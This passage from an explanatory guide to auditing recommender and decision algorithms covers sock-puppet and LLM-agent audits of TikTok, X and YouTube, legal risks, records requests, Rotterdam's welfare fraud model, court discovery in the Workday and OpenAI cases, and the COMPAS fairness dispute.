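Over the next six days of scrolling, the accounts in the *Nature* study played up to ten seconds of each recommended video, at ten videos an hour, and paused in between to avoid detection. The team reloaded the app before each session because TikTok loads some videos in advance, and those would not have reflected the account's latest activity.

The recommendations included 176,252 different videos, too many to label by hand. The team found English transcripts for 40,264 of them, about 23%, and analysed only those. Three large language models judged whether each transcript was political and, if so, which party it supported or attacked. The team used the majority answer as the label. Three political science students labelled 500 of the same transcripts so the team could compare the models' answers with human ones.

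The students also watched samples of videos that had no transcript. A smaller share of these were political, but the political ones had a similar partisan mix. Researchers can therefore use the transcripts to compare the parties, but would overestimate how much of the whole feed was political if they relied on the transcripts alone.

### Comparing the feeds

Two accounts with identical histories do not see identical feeds, so the auditor needs to know how much they differ by chance. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of accounts that behaved in exactly the same way and counted the videos that only one of them saw. Yan and Wu used a statistic that builds the same comparison in. For each video, they measured how much the order of comments differed between every pair of accounts, and ranked the pairs from most to least similar. The statistic is

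R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1) / 4),

where r_B is the average rank of pairs from different political groups, r_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. If R is near zero, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts differ from each other no more than accounts within each group do. If it is near 1, almost all the largest differences are between the groups. To see what chance alone would produce, Yan and Wu reshuffled the comment lists among the accounts 1,000 times and recalculated R each time.

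The audit covered 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election. All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but for more than a quarter of the videos, the order differed noticeably by political group (R above 0.25). The difference was largest where one side dominated the discussion.

Ibrahim and colleagues scored each account from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share of its political videos that favoured Democrats from the share that favoured Republicans. They counted an attack on one party as favouring the other. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts received from theirs, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. These figures are probably percentage points, because they add up to 19, which matches the overall skew of about 0.2 on the team's scale.

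Attacks accounted for most of the difference in opposing content. Democratic accounts saw videos attacking Democrats at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw videos attacking Republicans at a rate of 5.8%. For videos praising the other party, the rates were 2.9% and 2.3%.

### Testing popularity as an explanation

TikTok might have recommended more Republican videos simply because they were more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated feeds driven only by popularity. For each week, they took the videos TikTok had shown their accounts up to then and drew random samples in which videos with more likes were more likely to be picked. They repeated this with comments, views, shares, follower counts and combinations of these, for dozens of models in all. If popularity explained the result, the simulated feeds should have shown a Republican skew of about 0.2. All of them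 fell well short of that, and many leaned Democratic.

A sample of comments gave no sign that Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans do with Democratic ones, which would have given TikTok a reason to send Democrats more opposing content. Comments favouring Republicans made up 12.9% of those on Democratic-leaning videos, and comments favouring Democrats made up 8.5% of those on Republican-leaning videos. The difference was in the wrong direction to explain the extra opposing content, and it was not statistically significant.

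TikTok also has information that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch each video. The team calculated that a Republican advantage on some hidden measure would have to be 9.4 times the largest one they found in the public measures to explain the skew.

These tests make general popularity an unlikely explanation for the skew. They are less able to rule out popularity among particular kinds of users, because TikTok predicts what each kind will watch, and public totals do not separate Republican viewers from Democratic ones. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim to know whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

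### Lost runs and short-lived results

The team lost 43% of the 567 runs it attempted. In late July and early August, the Texas phones lost their internet connection when nobody was available to fix them. In another week, TikTok's bot detection ended some runs. Judging by the number of accounts per condition, about 67% of the New York runs succeeded, compared with 54% in Georgia and 52% in Texas.

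The team compared each Democratic account with a Republican account in the same state and week. It counted the same number of videos from both, using the shorter run as the limit, and dropped the pair if either account had seen fewer than 150. Its registered plan had set the minimum at 500, but the accounts watched fewer videos than expected. Pairing prevents a bad week from affecting only one party's results. It would not help if TikTok suspended one party's accounts more readily, so an audit should report account losses separately for each condition, as this one did.

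After 11 November 2024, TikTok strengthened its bot detection and the team could not collect any more data. The team therefore could not test whether the skew continued after the election.

An audit describes a platform only at the time it was run. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months reproducing earlier TikTok audits, partly because the website's code had changed and the old scripts no longer worked. An earlier audit had found that following an account affected recommendations most, but more than three years later, watching a video had the strongest effect. Mosnar and colleagues also found that their conclusions could change completely with the choice of measure, or with small changes in the topics that the accounts watched. The effect of the choice of measure is another reason to register it in advance, as Kline and colleagues did.

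### Separating who an account claims to be from how it behaves

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform shows older users more toxic posts. One account gives its age as 60 and behaves like a typical 60-year-old, and 6% of the posts in its feed are toxic. Another gives its age as 25 and behaves like a typical 25-year-old, and 4% of the posts in its feed are toxic. The two-point gap could come from the stated age, the behaviour or both. A third account that claims to be 25 but behaves like the 60-year-old could separate the two effects. If 5.5% of the posts in its feed were toxic, stated age would account for 0.5 points of the gap and behaviour for 1.5 points.

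Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, designed an audit around this third account. The quantity they estimate is

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π].

Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its expected value. S is the trait visible to the platform, with value s₁ for one account and s₀ for the other. π is the rule for how an account responds to each post, and it is the same for both accounts. Δ is the change in the expected outcome when the visible trait changes but the response rule does not. An ordinary sock-puppet audit that gives its "older" and "younger" accounts different habits changes π as well as S.

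Accounts that follow the same rule can still act differently. If the platform shows the "older" account different posts, the rule will produce different likes, which will shape what the account sees next. Δ includes this feedback, as it should, because a real user would experience it too.

The team had a large language model, GPT-4o, control the accounts to keep the rule constant without reducing it to a simple script. Each of the 14 personas had an age, sex, location, race, education and political outlook based on US survey data. For each post, the model received the persona and the post's text, and chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. The team ran 80 accounts per persona on X, or 1,120 in total, from 5 to 28 November 2024. For each persona, 20 accounts displayed its own traits. Three other sets of 20 displayed a different age, sex or location,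 while the instructions to the model stayed the same.

X offers both an algorithmic feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following. Every account used both, and the team measured the difference in content between them. Averaged across personas, the visible traits had almost no effect. The team tested three traits against six kinds of content, and only two of the 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level. A higher stated age added 0.8 percentage points of toxic content, and a more urban location removed 1.6 points of polarising content. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

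These null results are harder to interpret for sex and location than for age. The team entered each account's age at registration, but signalled sex only through the display name and location only through the network address. X may have ignored a user's sex, or it may never have inferred it. The team could not check which, although checking that the platform has inferred a trait is as important as checking that conditioning has worked.

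Opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average, as with men and women in the hiring experiment. When the team estimated effects separately for each persona, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the traits had no effect on any persona. Each group had only 20 accounts, so the team treats this part as exploratory, and no single persona's result deserves much weight.

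Comparing the two feeds gave clearer results. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed, and their share was 23% higher in the algorithmic feed, For You. The share of left-leaning posts did not change significantly. The share of toxic posts rose by 39%, from 3.9% to about 5.4%. For You also includes posts from people the user does not follow, so these figures measure the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

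### Whether invented accounts resemble people

Most sock puppets are new accounts with one interest, while real users have several interests and years of history. Sock puppets can also behave unrealistically. In the *Nature* study, a Democratic account watched every video for ten seconds, including those attacking Democrats. A real Democrat might have swiped those away and seen fewer of them later. Republican accounts behaved the same way, so the comparison between parties is fair, but the amount of opposing content may not match what people see. Using a language model to choose an account's actions makes its behaviour more varied, though nobody knows how closely GPT-4o's choices match those of the people it imitates.

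Even with realistic accounts, an auditor needs to compare what the accounts watch with what real users would have watched without the recommender. If an account always clicks the top recommendation and ends up watching extreme videos, the recommender may not be to blame, because the person the account represents might have chosen equally extreme videos anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by copying real people. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels.

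For each person's viewing history, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed one fixed rule, which was to watch the first video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The researchers took the partisanship of the videos watched by the account copying the person and subtracted the partisanship of those watched by each rule-following account. A positive difference means the person's choices were more partisan than the recommendations.

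The average difference was positive under all three rules. It was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the accounts had watched 30 to 40 videos from the new history, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

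This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations at that time pushed far-right viewers further right. It does not show what the same people would have watched on a site without recommendations, because recommendations had probably influenced the recorded histories too. The experiments took place in early 2023, so they cannot test older claims about YouTube, which changed its algorithm in 2019. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how the recommender responded.

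### Checking against real users

Auditors can also collect data from real users. In data donation, people request their own data from a platform, as European law entitles them to, and pass it to researchers. One TikTok study, which Yan and Wu summarise, used the records of 347 people and found that following and liking quickly narrowed what they saw. Volunteers can also install a browser extension, a small program that can copy what a website shows them as they use it. Donated files can cover years of past activity but contain only what the platform chooses to record. An extension records the page itself, but only from installation onwards and usually only on a computer, so it misses people who use a phone app.

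Neither method lets the researcher change one trait and hold everything else constant. Volunteers also differ from other users, and they may be reluctant to reveal a medical condition or their sexual orientation, whereas an auditor can assign these traits to an invented account. Data from real users are therefore most useful for checking whether sock puppets behave realistically and whether the results from sock puppets hold for real users.

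A rough check of this kind is possible for X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the feeds of 806 American users in February 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter. The data included each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds from the same moment. The algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones, whichever party the user supported. Morosini and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with sock-puppet accounts 21 months later. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it less likely that the sock-puppet result comes from the accounts' artificial behaviour.

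The real feeds also suggested why right-leaning accounts had an advantage. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, posts by Elon Musk, the platform's owner, reached 94 people through the chronological feed and 179 through the algorithmic one. Accounts gained visibility if Musk replied to them or shared their posts, or if they posted more agitating material. Once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for these factors and for verification status, the advantage disappeared.

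Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content favouring their own party. This fits the audit's results but is weaker evidence, because people described their feeds from memory and the sample was not representative.

### Legal risk

Most platforms prohibit fake accounts and automated collection in their terms of service. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. Researchers feared that breaking a platform's terms counted as such access, and Christian Sandvig and others sued the government over the Act. Two of them planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that breaking a website's terms of service does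 not in itself violate the Act. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a threat of prosecution.

The following year, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database, which his department's rules forbade. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. It did not decide whether a contract can put information off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

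These rulings make it unlikely that an auditor will be prosecuted for opening an invented account on a public service. The risk is greater after a platform has told the auditor to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

*Sandvig*, which Morosini and colleagues cite as allowing researchers to break terms of service, concerned only criminal law. A platform can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022 a court found that hiQ, a company that collected LinkedIn profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors used fake accounts. Consumer Reports' *New Paper* lists copyright law as another obstacle and notes that many auditors cannot afford to defend even a strong case.

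Platforms have also acted against researchers who used other methods. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded political advertisements. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. Data donation is safer in this respect because users are exercising a legal right to their own data.

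A safe harbour would protect researchers from liability if they followed certain rules, such as protecting users' privacy. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook in 2018 to add one to its terms of service, and Consumer Reports recommends creating one through legislation. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US Senate bill, would have given researchers more access to platform data, but it expired in two successive Congresses. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a separate way to get data.

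In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect researchers from both legal action and account loss. Legal protection alone would not have kept TikTok from suspending the audit accounts. Account protection is harder to design for a sock-puppet audit, because a platform that exempts research accounts in advance has to know which ones they are, and could then show them different content. A right to appeal after a suspension would avoid this problem, because researchers would not have to identify their accounts until the platform had suspended them.

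## How to obtain records of what a system did

Outsiders can't use paired tests or sock-puppet audits on a welfare fraud score, because nobody can safely pose as a claimant, so they have to rely on outcome data. Many such systems belong to public bodies, and in most democracies freedom-of-information laws let people make a records request, a legal demand for documents or data that a public body holds. Those laws rarely cover private companies, so outsiders obtain company records through access rights, published datasets or lawsuits.

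### What to ask for

A table with one row for every person the system scored, including those it did not flag, is more useful to request than "the algorithm." That term is vague, and code alone would not show whom the system flagged. A list of only the flagged people is not enough to compare how often the system flagged different groups. Suppose an agency reveals that 600 of the 1,000 people it flagged were women. If 6,000 of the 10,000 people it scored were women, it flagged 10% of each sex. If only 4,000 were women, it flagged 15% of the women and 6.7% of the men.

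| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Case number in place of a name | Linking records about the same person |
| Score, and the threshold in force | Finding cases just above and below the cut-off |
| Reason for selection (score, tip or random check) | Separating the model's choices from those of staff |
| Final decision, and who made it | Seeing how often staff overruled the score |
| Later outcome | Checking whether the score was right |
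| Dates of score, decision and outcome | Spotting changes in policy and cases still open |
| Model version | Keeping results from different models apart |
| Sex, age band, ethnicity or a proxy such as district | Comparing groups |

The random checks are especially valuable because they show how common fraud or error is among people the model would have ignored. The request should also cover the data dictionary, which explains the codes. Rotterdam's fraud model, for example, had numerical codes for 265 languages, and the city admitted it did not know what code 0 meant, although many recipients had it.

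Documents help the evaluator interpret the table. The contract shows what the vendor promised, who owns the data and whether the agency may inspect the model. Validation studies show how accurate the agency believed the model was. Manuals explain what staff should do with a high score, and impact assessments list the risks the agency knew about. Promotional material can also be useful. The reporters who investigated Rotterdam wrote for the Pulitzer Center that a white paper by the city's contractor, Accenture, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", which gave them a clear claim to test.

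Some of these records may not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) identifies incomplete documentation and poor logging as common obstacles to audits. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, so a requester can ask for both by name where those requirements apply.

### Finding the holder, narrowing and appealing

Several bodies may hold copies of the same data, and the one that runs the system is often the least willing to share it. ProPublica got scores produced by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, from a Florida sheriff's office rather than the vendor, and Lighthouse Reports got the Swedish benefits data from a supervisory agency. Procurement notices usually name a system's vendor, and public registers of algorithms, such as the Dutch government's, describe some systems.

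The evaluator can start with a short request for the manual, the list of database fields and the retention schedule, which shows when the agency will delete the data. A second request can then use the agency's own terms. If the agency objects that the request is too large, the evaluator should give up years or offices before fields or unflagged cases, because a complete table for one year supports more analysis than a partial table for five. In the UK, a central government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of staff time at the official rate, so the evaluator should ask for an estimate and cut the request to fit the limit.

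US federal agencies have 20 working days to answer a records request, and the requester can sue if they miss the deadline. If an agency refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency and can then go to a federal court, where the agency must justify what it withheld. A requester who wins may recover legal fees. EU institutions have 15 working days to answer. If they refuse, the requester can ask them to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman for free or sue in the EU's General Court.

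### Answering a refusal

An agency generally has no duty to create a record, so a request for "the error rate for women" fails if nobody has calculated it. A request for the underlying rows should not fail for that reason. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a query to extract data from an existing database does not create a new record. If a contractor stores the data, the requester can argue that the contractor holds it on the agency's behalf, which under UK law counts as the agency holding it. The absence of a record can also be a finding, as when France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

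Privacy is a good reason to withhold names, but rarely to withhold every row. The requester can accept age bands instead of birth dates and districts instead of addresses. The agency could also provide a table of counts for each combination of group, score band, decision and outcome, or let the requester analyse the rows on its premises. However, Zaccour and colleagues found that coarser data makes comparisons between groups less accurate.

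Agencies that look for fraud often argue, as Sweden's did, that disclosure would help people evade detection. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold investigative techniques if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people break the law. The argument is strong for the exact rules of a model in use, but weak for a table of past decisions or for traits that people cannot change, such as age, which was by far the most important variable in Rotterdam's model. The requester can therefore ask for outcomes only, or for a retired version of the model. Secrecy can also count against a government in court. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national fraud-detection system, partly because the state would not disclose how its risk model worked.

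### Trade secrets after *Argus Leader*

Vendors often mark their documents as confidential, and a 2019 US Supreme Court decision made such documents easier to withhold. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps every year. The department withheld the figures under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. Since the 1970s, courts had usually required evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm before allowing agencies to use this exemption.

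In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court rejected the test that treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm. Such information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. A vendor's validation study can therefore be confidential even if its release would not hurt the vendor, and so can test results that AI developers give federal agencies in confidence.

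Requesters can still contest an agency's use of Exemption 4. The exemption covers only information the government obtains from outside, so it should not protect an agency's own list of the people it investigated. The information must also be commercial, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that the workforce diversity figures contractors report to the government are not commercial. Since 2016, an agency that withholds information must also foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, though judges disagree about how much this requirement adds after *Argus Leader*. The agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. State and local agencies, which run many welfare and policing systems, follow their own states' laws.

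European rules on when authorities can withhold company information vary. In the UK, an authority that withholds information to protect commercial interests must show that disclosure would be likely to harm them, then weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. Dutch law lets an authority withhold company information it received in confidence without weighing the public interest. EU institutions can protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, requested documents under that rule about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project on automated lie detection for travellers. The General Court ruled in 2021 that the agency that held the documents could protect the companies' technology, but had wrongly withheld parts that did not reveal it. Breyer appealed for the rest and lost in 2023.

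### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam officials ranked the city's welfare recipients by a fraud score and referred about 1,000 of them a year for investigation, which could mean a home visit. To get the code, training data and model file for a system of this kind, Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 requests across a dozen countries. It went through correspondence or appeals in almost all of those countries and paid fees in some, such as Ireland.

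*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what Rotterdam released. In reply to the first request, the city sent the code used to train the model, a list of variables with their importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. Over the following year it added descriptions of the variables and, in autumn 2022, the trained model. No other city provided its model file, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023). Rotterdam had put the system on hold in mid-2021, which probably weakened any argument that disclosure would help people cheat.

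Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent an HTML file with charts showing how each variable was distributed. In the file's source code, the reporters found the real rows behind the charts, covering about 12,700 people but without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident and asked the reporters to delete them. The reporters decided that the public interest justified keeping the data until publication. With the charts alone, they could have invented recipients with plausible individual traits, but they would not have known which traits occur together.

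The reporters could not score anybody with the training code, because it only describes how to build a model. The model file contained the result of training, 500 small decision trees whose outputs combine into a score. The records request gave them query access, because they could run the model file on their own computers with any inputs they liked.

The reporters made two copies of the dataset, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. This is a paired test that compares each person with themselves, and it shows the score as well as the decision. Like the city, the reporters counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall in that group, and people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as people with good Dutch. Changing age alone raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

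The model file also let the reporters separate the effect of a trait from the effects of related traits. In the original data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, which a table of scores would also have shown. The reporters needed the model to find out what happened when they gave everyone one child and changed nothing else. The factor was then only 1.09, so much of the parents' disadvantage came from related traits, such as having been in a relationship.

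The city withheld the records of who had actually committed fraud, so the reporters could not calculate error rates or rule out that young people's higher scores reflected more fraud. There are still reasons to doubt the model's accuracy. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50% better than random selection. The training data included 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Rotterdam's code contained a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

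The whole effort took nearly two years, but a simpler system can take less time. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how reporters spent four months obtaining the *fraudescorekaart*, a scorecard that some Dutch municipalities used to select benefit recipients for extra checks. The scorecard consisted of a spreadsheet and a script, so the reporters could reconstruct the calculation and publish a version that anyone can query.

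### Private companies: access rights and public datasets

Data donation relies on people's right to a copy of their personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to lenders and employers as well as platforms. The first copy is free, and the company has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. If a significant decision was fully automated, the person can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain which personal data it used and how, and that giving a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

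Each reply covers only one person, so an evaluator has to recruit many people and have them all request the same fields. In 2018 the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany collected people's records from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, this way. People with surprisingly bad scores are more likely to take part, so the collected records can reveal errors but not how common they are. Companies can also resist requests. Drivers who sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam in 2020 for information about automated decisions won much of it only on appeal in 2023. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection, which could make collective requests harder.

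Some records are public because a law requires it. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 makes most mortgage lenders report every application, and regulators publish the results each year. Each published record gives the lender's decision and the applicant's race, sex, income and debt level. It also names any automated underwriting system the lender used, but omits that system's recommendation and the applicant's credit score. The Markup analysed more than two million applications from 2019 and found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Lenders, who had opposed making credit scores public, objected that the analysis lacked them.

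The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit to a public database their reasons for each decision to remove or restrict content, and to state whether they used automation. The database is large and free, but the platforms fill in the fields themselves, and it does not include the content they removed.

### Court discovery

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and subpoena third parties. It can produce private records that are unavailable by any other route, but only for someone with grounds to sue. A judge decides how much discovery is proportionate to the case, and protective orders often keep the material from the public.

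*Mobley v. Workday* shows how discovery can miss the most important fields. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to manage hiring. He and other applicants allege that its screening features disadvantage people who are Black, disabled or over 40. They asked for internal audit data and for "all applicant flow data" of several companies, according to an early discovery order, the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). They were slow to seek this data elsewhere. Judge Rita Lin noted in the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had not yet subpoenaed any third party.

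*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs' two main requests, for Workday's bias tests and for applicants' data. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not control the applicants' data, because it had no legal right to obtain it from customers on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire. Those reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cannot replace records of how applicants scored.

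In November 2026 Workday opposed certification of the proposed classes and asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery do not contain it. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' accounts are not a random sample, so this similarity is weak evidence about the software, but complete records from both groups of employers would allow a useful comparison. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

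The New York Times and other publishers obtained far more data from OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and wanted conversation logs to find out how often. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, but left out business and API customers. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for the full sample, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The full sample is much better for an evaluation, because search results depend on the owner's search method and can't be used to calculate a rate.

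The News Plaintiffs (2026) dispute the quality of the sample. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, they allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages, and such conversations may be more likely to include copying from news sites. The first version OpenAI supplied, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, or almost 1,000 per conversation. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026.

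In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI litigation. The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they could show what the model did without the filter.

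PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million, and the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. The count covers consumer conversations that OpenAI had kept and would not include close paraphrases. Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that Stein had accepted 56 outside briefs and would take up the question soon.

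### Time and cost

Published data are the cheapest source to start with, and they may show which missing fields are worth requesting formally. Researchers can pursue records requests and access requests at the same time. Discovery makes sense mainly for people who already have a reason to sue, though researchers can take part as expert witnesses. Litigation can also be expensive; the New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024.

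| Route | Time | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records request | Four months for the Dutch scorecard, nearly two years for Rotterdam | Staff time and sometimes fees; more if it goes to court | Mostly public bodies only |
| Individual access right | One to three months, or years if the company resists | Free for each person; recruiting volunteers takes work | One person's data per request |
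| Mandatory public dataset | Immediate once published | Free | The law or regulator chooses the fields |
| Court discovery | About 20 months from the first request for ChatGPT logs to a usable sample; over three years in *Mobley* without applicants' ages | Potentially millions of dollars | Needs a lawsuit, and much of the evidence stays sealed |

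## How to analyse outcome records

An evaluator with a table of scores, decisions and outcomes can calculate error rates in minutes, but interpreting them takes longer, as it did in the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that US courts use.

### The COMPAS dispute

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used scores that ProPublica had requested from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica kept the people the county had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted defendants as reoffenders if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated scores above 4, which the vendor labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending.

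| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

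Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant the same for Black and white defendants. Among those with that rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV).

Both claims follow from the same table. ProPublica divided the false alarms by everyone who had no new arrest, while Northpointe's measure divides by everyone rated higher risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that connects the two:

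FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate, meaning the share of the group that reoffends. To derive it, take a group of N people. Of the pN who reoffend, the score correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN. Of the (1 − p)N who do not, it wrongly flags FPR(1 − p)N. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so

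FPR(1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)pN,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives the identity.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 0.47. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 0.20. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

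In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If white defendants had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%, lower than that of Black defendants solely because of their lower base rate. Most of the gap that ProPublica found is therefore associated with the difference in base rates.

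The false positive gap may still have been avoidable. When base rates differ, equal PPVs force a gap in false positive rates, false negative rates or both. In the example, a score could have a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups and keep its PPV of 0.6, but it would then miss 70% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova found that moving the COMPAS cut-off to 7, as some of ProPublica's critics preferred, did not remove the imbalance.

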